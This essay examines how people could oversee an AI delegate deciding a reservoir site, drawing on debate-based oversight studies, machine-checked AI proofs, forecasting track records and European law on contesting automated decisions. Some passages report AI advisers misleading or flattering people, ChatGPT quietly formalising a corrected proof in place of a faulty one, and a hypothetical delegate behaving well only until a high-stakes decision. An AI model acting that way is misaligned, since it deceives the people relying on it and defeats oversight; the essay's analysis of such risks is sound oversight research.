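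Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still strong enough to evaluate their arguments. They did not test this directly, and debate did help non-expert people, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters.

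*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that could be checked automatically. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

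Adding the critic improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked less when there was a critic. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict under consultancy, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's output. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before relying on a critic.

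Letting the two systems cooperate can produce better answers, but it makes the judge less important. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In one condition, the models had to keep defending their first answers. In another, they worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. A weaker model then judged the result.

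| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate by about 13 points, but accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time. The models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge adopted their agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so it was hardly checking anything. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to find the truth. If the two reservoir systems shared a mistake, or one misled the other, a judge like this would approve the result.

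### Splitting up the reservoir decision

The cost estimates are the easiest part of the delegate's reasons to check piece by piece. The moor would cost £60 million more than the valley but spare 40 households, which the delegate values at £1.2 million each, or £48 million in total. The valley therefore comes out ahead by only £12 million, so if the moor's estimate was inflated by slightly more than that, the correct figure would favour the moor.

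The villagers' accountant could borrow a method from auditors and draw pounds at random instead of budget lines. If at least £12 million of the moor's £460 million is false, each draw has at least a 2.6% chance of landing on an inflated item. With 114 draws, she would have a 95% chance of finding one. Larger errors are easier to find because they contain more pounds. She couldn't find costs missing from the valley's estimate this way, since a missing item has no pounds to draw. A rival AI system might notice them.

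Much of the hydrology can also be checked in parts. The hydrologist can compare rainfall figures with the gauge records. Computer models of groundwater solve large sets of equations, and she can check a proposed solution by putting the numbers back into the equations, which is far easier than solving them. These checks could show that the delegate calculated correctly, but not that its equations describe the fractured rock under the valley.

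That gap matters most for the eighty-year forecast, because nobody can yet compare it with the outcome. A debate might reduce the disagreement to something measurable now, such as how wide the cracks are at a certain depth, which the judge could check by ordering a borehole. If the two systems disagreed about a method that no hydrologist has mastered, the judge would have to decide which system to believe. Prover-estimator debate might not help either, since a forecast in which each year's result depends on the last could be too sensitive to small errors.

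The value of £1.2 million per household is a different kind of problem, because there is no correct figure to check it against. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements like this from their guarantees. A debater could still point out that the moor becomes the better choice if the value is above £1.5 million. The villagers would then know which number to argue about, and could do so without knowing any hydrology.

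## A proof checked by machine before people understood it

The villagers' hydrologist could check only a sample of the delegate's steps, but a computer can check every step of an argument written in a language exact enough for it to process. Mathematicians have such languages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem, and a computer had checked the whole proof before mathematicians understood it.

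### Stirring a fluid until the equations fail

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts moving smoothly always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a *blowup*. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for an answer.

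Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay accepts four kinds of answer. Two would show that smooth flows last for ever, and two would show that they can break down. The second pair allow an outside force to push the fluid, but the force must stay smooth even at the moment the flow breaks down. This condition makes the problem hard. Without it, anyone could invent a flow that speeds up to infinity, work out what force would produce it, and claim the prize.

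OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of Clay's problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company used groups of AI agents, which are language models that can run code, read saved web pages and send each other messages. It asked some groups to prove that smooth flows last and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without internal friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start.

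The proof is 166 pages long. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which gets longer, thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, although its total energy stays finite. The version of the problem in which nothing pushes the fluid remained open, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He suspects that OpenAI drew on their approach, which OpenAI denies.

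### What Lean checks

OpenAI had a second model, GPT-6 Astra, write a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs. This took another 17 hours. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms of mathematics or from steps it has already accepted. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean then flags the proof as incomplete. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Because the kernel checks every step, it should catch a single bad one among millions, which a reviewer checking steps at random would probably miss.

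But the kernel checks only the formal statement it is given. Suppose OpenAI's version had required the force to be smooth up to the blowup but not at it. Someone could then have proved the theorem by inventing a flow and calculating the force to match, and Lean would have accepted the proof. Somebody has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that they express the intended problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) described this check as part of an independent review that mathematicians had not finished as of September.

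Comparing statements is much less work than reading the proof. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem in one sentence. In plain words, some smooth force acting for a limited time in a limited region can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed with finite energy, however thick the fluid is. A specialist can compare the paper's sentence with Clay's wording without knowing why the theorem is true.

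### The paper and the code

Lean also can't show that a proof written in English is correct, even when an AI system has supposedly translated that proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a faulty proof of it. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced code based on the correct version, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. A reader who knew only that the code had been accepted might have thought the faulty proof was sound.

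They then found mismatches in OpenAI's files. At one point in the paper, controlling the first m derivatives (rates of change) of a solution requires m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The Lean version requires m + 5, a stronger assumption that makes the result weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound than the paper does, using a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any task a computer can be programmed to do reliably. But that theorem covers every possible text, so it gives little indication of whether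 careful people could translate this one.

Mathematicians can accept two different proofs of a theorem, since either would establish it. The difference would matter to a court following *Chenery*, because it upholds an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. Suppose the reservoir delegate published 400 readable pages and a machine-checked proof that did not match them. The villagers would be disputing the pages while the decision rested on the proof. Neither document would necessarily show how the delegate had actually chosen the valley.

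### Eight weeks of reading

Mathematicians quickly came to believe the result but learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said there was a consensus that the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. But he also said the paper was "not written for humans" and mathematicians had not yet learned much from it. It did not show which parts mattered and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford had also found the proof hard to learn from, and said the point of the problem had never been only to get an answer.

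Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, then worked out how to explain the proof. By the end of September, they had given a readable account of the first half in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. They covered the rest in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* in early November, about eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

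In their account, the proof starts with a shrinking vortex that almost satisfies the equations. Its speed grows without limit as the remaining time approaches zero. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, the lower bound on the vortex's top speed rises slightly more than tenfold. But a leftover term also becomes infinite, and it can't be treated as the outside force because that force must be smooth.

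The second half of the proof removes the leftover by adding rapid ripples to the flow. A wave that swings between +1 and −1 averages zero, but its square averages one half. Similarly, the ripples' velocities average to zero, but the products of those velocities do not, so the ripples carry momentum from one part of the flow to another. Their strength and direction are chosen so that this momentum cancels the leftover. The ripples introduce smaller errors, which repeated corrections shrink until only a smooth force remains.

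Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they did more than paraphrase. They devised a new model to explain the vortex's core more clearly, and they reconstructed the pressure once in each round of corrections, instead of several times as in OpenAI's manuscript. Changes like these would be hard to make without following the argument.

People did come to understand this proof, though only after a machine had checked it. They may have done so fairly quickly because the ideas were not entirely new to them. Lei and Ren point out that mathematicians who study fluids already used oscillations to supply a missing stress, and they list many related constructions. The proof seems to have been hard to follow mainly because it was long and badly written. A proof built on concepts that nobody had yet learned could take much longer to understand, and so could the delegate's new theory of fractured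 rock.

Formal acceptance will take longer still. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to spend at least two years in print and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before September 2028. Lei and Ren's papers provide valuable outside scrutiny but don't replace a journal's review. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

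### Certified and still unread

With two later results, specialists went further and vouched for proofs they don't fully understand. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they were satisfied about two weeks later, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the right problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. By then OpenAI had not shared that proof with anyone else who might understand it.

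Alpöge went further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. He released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the checkers used several separate programs, so a mistake would go unnoticed only if every program missed it. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains ideas that people can use elsewhere, or how long it will take to find them.

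In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante expects such proofs to make human experts more valuable, because when knowledge becomes harder to understand, people will pay more for anyone who can understand even part of it. That would be good for mathematicians, but the villagers would have to pay more for the hydrologist.

### No theorem about the valley

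Lean could take over some of the hydrologist's work. If the delegate supplied a formal proof that it had done the forecast's ten million small calculations correctly, a computer could check every one. It could check official decisions in the same way when they apply a precise rule to agreed facts, such as calculating the interest on unpaid tax.

Choosing the valley is different because people haven't agreed on a formal statement of what makes a site the right one. Lean would certify that the valley is cheaper than the moor if each displaced household counts as a cost of £1.2 million, and that the moor is cheaper if each counts as £1.6 million. The villagers and the delegate disagree about which value to use, and a proof can't resolve that disagreement.

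Much of the law uses words that are just as hard to turn into a formal statement. The magistrate in the Uber case had to decide whether the company was a "fit and proper" operator after it had repaired most of its faults. Parliament could replace that phrase with a formula based on the number and seriousness of breaches, and a computer could check the result. But people would then argue about the formula, and the magistrate could no longer allow for circumstances Parliament had not foreseen. A central bank has a more precise goal, such as 2% inflation, but no agreed statement of which interest rate will achieve it.

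Another problem is that checking a proof doesn't check the facts it starts from. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly all of them accept, but the reservoir forecast starts from surveys and a theory about cracks in rock. The Navier–Stokes proof is about the equations, and real water will never do what it describes. A machine-checked proof about groundwater would also be about equations rather than real water.

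OpenAI could safely ask some agents to prove a statement and others to prove its opposite, because the kernel can't accept both proofs as long as the rules of mathematics are consistent. If ten groups of agents each argued for a different reservoir site, no kernel could check their arguments and reject nine of them.

The villagers would also struggle to find readers like Lei and Ren. Navier–Stokes was among the most famous problems in mathematics, so specialists were willing to spend weeks on a badly written solution without being hired. Few hydrologists would do the same for one village's reservoir, and Uber had only 21 days to lodge its appeal.

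## Trusting a record of results in place of reasons

If nobody can follow the delegate's reasons, the villagers could skip the 400 pages and ask how its earlier choices turned out. A *track record* is a verified history of a decision-maker's predictions or decisions and their outcomes. People can use one without understanding how the decision-maker thinks.

### An eclipse over Santa Fe

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and concluded that their past success may be the best evidence. The experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice who can't assess them. Counting how many other experts agree can mislead, because they may all be repeating what one teacher told them.

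Goldman argued that novices can check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a claim that is out of their reach today may be within it later. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such claims right probably has special knowledge, especially if each question has too many possible answers for guesswork, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Experts with good records can then vouch for people they have trained or assessed. The villagers couldn't extend trust to a superhuman delegate in this way unless they let one AI system vouch for another.

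Doctors have long relied on evidence that a treatment works, even when they couldn't explain why. They prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Some treatments based on plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

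London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own predictions and undervalue statistical methods. He thinks that where people know little about causes, careful tests of accuracy deserve more trust than explanations. He warns that people could die if a system is chosen over a more accurate one because it is easier to understand. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

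*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate when they work together. A hospital could check this much as Nevada could test its referees. It would also soon see how its patients fared, whereas results are rarely known so quickly with reservoirs.

### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasts are probabilities, so a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance isn't simply wrong if it doesn't happen. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, squares the difference between each probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the squares over all the forecasts.

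Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and eight happen. She scores 0.2² = 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. A second forecaster, who gives all ten a 100% chance, scores 0 eight times and 1 twice, for an average of 0.20. A third, who gives all ten a 50% chance, averages 0.25.

If the first forecaster believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening, she can't expect a better score by reporting any other probability. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty about the probability, but not about the reasons for it.

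Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. If one dam in a hundred fails, someone who knows only that rate can give each dam a 1% chance of failing and score about 0.01.

### The AI record in 2026

Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters still beat AI systems, and projected that the systems could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were level with the best human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

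These are impressive results on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance, but they cover only some kinds of forecasting. The cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and its questions concerned events no more than four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

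Even a spectacular success is weak evidence of skill. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. He may well have a good system, but newspapers don't write about the people who lost their money. Project Syndicate describes some sceptics who warn that famous experts could even be worse than obscure ones, because the media cater to popular prejudices. To avoid this selective reporting, somebody has to decide in advance which forecasts will count and then publish all the results.

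### How much a clean record proves

The villagers would mostly care about rare disasters. Suppose a delegate has made *n* decisions and none has ended in disaster. If each decision had the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The hydrologist's 59 random checks came from the same formula.

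A committee that meets eight times a year makes 160 rate decisions in twenty years. If none leads to disaster, the upper bound on the chance of disaster is 3/160, or about 1.9% per decision. A committee with that failure rate would have about a 14% chance of causing a disaster in any one year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a disaster, or 3,750 years of meetings. Thirty successful reservoirs would leave an upper bound of nearly 10% per reservoir.

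The true rate could be far below the upper bound. Human committees have short records too, so it would be unfair to reject an AI delegate only because its record is short. However, outsiders can also follow the human committee's reasoning.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, which is doubtful. Decisions made in the same calm decade are made under similar economic conditions, so 160 of them may amount to only a few independent tests. An AI system could build up a record faster, since copies of it could rule on 30,000 benefit claims in a short time. But if every copy had a flaw that appeared only in a recession, 30,000 rulings in good times would not reveal it.

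### Outcomes nobody sees

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who jails every doubtful defendant will have an excellent record with those she releases, even if many of those she jailed would have returned too.

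Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution using bail cases from New York City. They compared lenient judges with stricter ones who had similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because they know how everyone in both groups behaved after release. The algorithm did better than the strict judges in comparisons like this, but the method can't show how defendants whom even lenient judges would jail would behave if released.

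The villagers have no equivalent of the lenient judge, since no one builds reservoirs at the rejected sites. If the valley's reservoir works for eighty years, it will count as a success in the delegate's record even if the moor would have been the better choice.

### Outcomes that come too late

Some results arrive too late for people to learn from them. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* gives the example of life-insurance underwriters, who approve policies many years before most claims come in. They therefore lack the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expert intuition needed.

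*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, but nobody can score the forecast before 2040 unless infections halve sooner. Even then, one result would be weak evidence of whether 7% was the right figure.

The reservoir forecast is for a date 240 times as far ahead as those in the Metaculus Cup, and events further in the future are harder to forecast. Hindustan Times cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

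Developers can avoid some of the waiting by testing systems on the past. Forecasting companies already give their systems snapshots of old data and score the systems' predictions of what happened next. Developers could give the reservoir delegate survey data from 1946 and ask it to forecast how the reservoirs of that time would perform up to 2026. But a model trained on modern text might already know the answers, which would make the test unfair. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the ideal test of long-range forecasting would use an AI system with no knowledge of modern events.

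Conditions can also change after a system has earned its record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. An event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty, but these forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters commonly start from how often similar things have happened before, and this method may work badly in a field that is changing so fast.

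### Four good answers and a bad one

Even if the delegate had a useful record, the villagers would have to learn from it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from such a record. In their third experiment, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. About half of the students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

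The researchers told the adviser to argue for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer. They chose a fifth question that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others didn't. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's wrong answer to the fifth question.

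| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers trusted the reliable adviser far more than the unreliable one. Those who didn't learn them couldn't tell the two apart. The reliable adviser persuaded 38% of them and the one that had been wrong every time persuaded 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even feedback did not fully protect people. In an earlier experiment, 61% sided with an adviser they knew had been wrong four times in a row when they felt unsure about the last question.

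Each row of the table comes from about 100 students, who had no financial reason to answer correctly. Villagers facing the loss of their homes would presumably try harder. But like the students who weren't given the answers, they would have nobody to tell them whether the delegate's forecast was right.

The 67% is also worrying because those students had good grounds to trust the adviser, and it then talked them out of something they had got right. A delegate might behave well only while it was building up a record, just as a borrower can repay twenty small loans to qualify for a large one that he never means to repay. The 3/*n* formula assumes that the next decision carries the same risk as the earlier ones, so it gives no protection against a delegate that can tell when a decision matters more. Testers can try to make practice cases look real, but they would find it hard to fake a decision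 as large as flooding a valley.

If a delegate gave bad advice, people might not know whether it had made a mistake or misled them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser followed instructions to mislead students, who rated the two explanations about equally likely.

A developer might also replace the delegate with a newer model that has no record of its own. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, so the researchers used GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so knowing how GPT-4.5 had influenced people would not have been a reliable way to predict how GPT-5 would.

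### Success at the wrong task

A record shows how well a system performs on whatever somebody chose to measure. One AI system that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The system's accuracy in predicting deaths under the usual treatment didn't show which patients needed treatment most.

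The reservoir delegate could have an equally good record at the wrong task. Thirty reservoirs finished on time and on budget would show that it could estimate costs, but not that £1.2 million is the right value to put on sparing a household from having to move. The government could ask displaced families ten years later how they were doing, but someone would still have to decide how much their answers should count against the money saved.

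### Reasons with dates in them

Requiring a delegate's reasons to include dated predictions that outsiders can score can get around some of these limits. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, users of AI forecasts can already cross-check their assumptions about connected events, such as the price of oil and war in the Middle East. Andrew Bailey did something similar when he stated a condition for cutting interest rates and then voted for a cut after inflation fell.

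Suppose the delegate prefers the valley because it thinks the cracks in the rock are narrow and will soon fill with silt. The villagers could require it to predict how much water each test borehole will lose in 90 days, and how far the water table will fall in a dry summer. They could compare those predictions with the readings without knowing any hydrology. The delegate might make 60 such predictions before anyone built a dam, so it would have a record on this site as well as on earlier reservoirs. If many of the predictions failed, the villagers would have strong evidence against its explanation.

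The delegate could improve its score by choosing easy predictions, so the villagers' hydrologist or a rival AI system should choose the questions. The delegate should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting the same readings as last year.

Good short-term predictions would still be little evidence about the distant future, because two theories about the rock can give the same prediction for next summer and different ones for 2106. If all 60 predictions came true, and they were independent, the 3/*n* formula would give an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that another prediction of the same kind would fail. That bound would not cover the eighty-year forecast, which is a different kind of prediction.

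The boreholes also wouldn't show whether the valley was a better choice than the moor. Drilling on the moor would help, but only by testing what the delegate said about the rock there. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if something else did, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Questions about what a choice would cause are harder still to score, because only one of the options ever happens. The institute is trying to get round this with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

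Accurate predictions about the rock also wouldn't show that the delegate chose the valley because of the rock. Testing its honesty would require it to predict its own choices as well. At £1.2 million per household, the valley beats the moor by £12 million, so the delegate should predict that it would choose the moor if the moor's cost fell from £460 million to £445 million. The operator could change that figure and run the delegate again the same day. If it still chose the valley, something other than cost and the number of households must have influenced it. If it switched to the moor, its stated reasons would look more honest, but it might still have settled on £1.2 million because that figure favoured the valley.

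## Challenging a decision without following its reasoning

If the delegate missed a street when it counted the houses in the valley, the villagers could prove the mistake without knowing anything about rock. They would need a right to see the data it used and someone with the power to act on the error. European law already gives people some of this when a computer makes a decision about them.

### Rights people already have

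The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation may automate them only if a contract makes this necessary, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

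The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights generously. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a lender had refused somebody a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, so Article 22 applied to the agency even though the lender made the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and understandable account of how the system had used their data, which a formula or a list of every step would not provide. It suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or a court, which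 decides how much to disclose.

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on these explanations. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a general explanation that people should get before the decision and a specific one, available on request, that sets out their data and how much each item counted. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* reports that the authority planned to publish the final guidance later that year.

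The draft is strict about systems that nobody can explain. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority thinks no current technique explains the most opaque models well enough, and that it wants organisations to work out whether they can meet their duty before they use one. The authority also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A model might answer that the square root of 9 is 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't describe the system, while the law requires something closer to a causal explanation. The example doesn't quite fit chains of thought, which can affect the answer.

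The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after more than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low ratings, with no human involved. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. On these grounds, it did not need to establish that any particular driver was honest or good at the job. Uber says its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and it has appealed.

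Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to assess benefit claims. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law has since postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people may not be able to rely on it until then.

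The California Privacy Protection Agency has given businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with its new rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. People will be able to ask how a system reached its result, and in many cases to opt out or appeal to a human. Colorado has postponed its own rules, which are now due in the same month. As passed in 2024, its law entitled people to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

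Most of these laws would do little for the villagers, because they protect individuals against decisions about themselves, and the choice of a valley is mainly a decision about land. If Parliament had authorised the delegate by statute, even the GDPR's right to contest a decision would not apply, because it covers only decisions based on contract or consent. The statute would have to provide its own safeguards. Britain has also loosened its version of the rules since 2025, though Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that organisations using the new freedom must still offer a human review.

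### An error somewhere in the neighbourhood

A right to an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if the explanation can show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that three popular kinds of explanation usually can't show this.

Suppose a bank lends to people who have more than an 80% chance of repaying, and a computer model estimates that chance from details such as their income and debts. A rejected applicant could argue that she would have repaid, though nobody can check this at the time. She could also argue that the model got it wrong because her details justify an estimate above 80%. The bank should accept either argument if she can prove it, because both appeal to the bank's own aims.

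A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned £200 a year more". The applicant might reply that £200 can't matter, so the bank should treat her the same as someone who earns £200 more. If she is right, the model made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the other applicant. She has therefore found an error close to her own case without showing that she should get the loan.

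The second method, LIME, estimates whether each detail raises or lowers the model's result for people similar to her. If it shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, something is probably wrong with the model. But the error might be in another applicant's estimate, or it might have put her at 55% when the right figure was 60%, which is still too low for approval. The third method, Anchors, finds a few facts that are nearly always enough to settle the model's decision in similar cases. If she thinks those facts are a bad reason for refusal, she again learns at most that the model has wrongly refused someone like her.

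All this assumes that her objection is sound, which it may not be. A bank may have a good reason to treat nearly identical people differently, as when it lends to an 18-year-old but not a 17-year-old. And since most models make errors somewhere, finding an error in a similar case does little to show that the decision in her case was wrong.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence strong enough to justify reversing a decision. None requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning.

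One way to challenge a decision without following its reasoning is to show that it relied on wrong data. If a bank refuses an applicant after recording somebody else's unpaid debt under her name, she can prove the error and ask the bank to run the model again. If the corrected data lead to approval, the bank can keep the refusal only by admitting that it doesn't trust its model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

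A person can also challenge a decision by pointing to evidence it didn't take into account. A student accused of cheating can show her professor early drafts of the essay, even if the detection software considered only the final text. An ideal predictor provably makes no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it. That supports a general duty to look at new evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular piece should change the result. Most prediction models cannot take in a box of handwritten notes, but a language model could read them, so newer systems may be easier to challenge in this respect.

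The third is *predictive multiplicity*, the existence of several equally well-supported models that disagree about the same case. It arises because developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Suppose a bank trains 100 models in the same way on the same records, and all are about equally accurate. Sixty would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve her. Whichever decision she deserves, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

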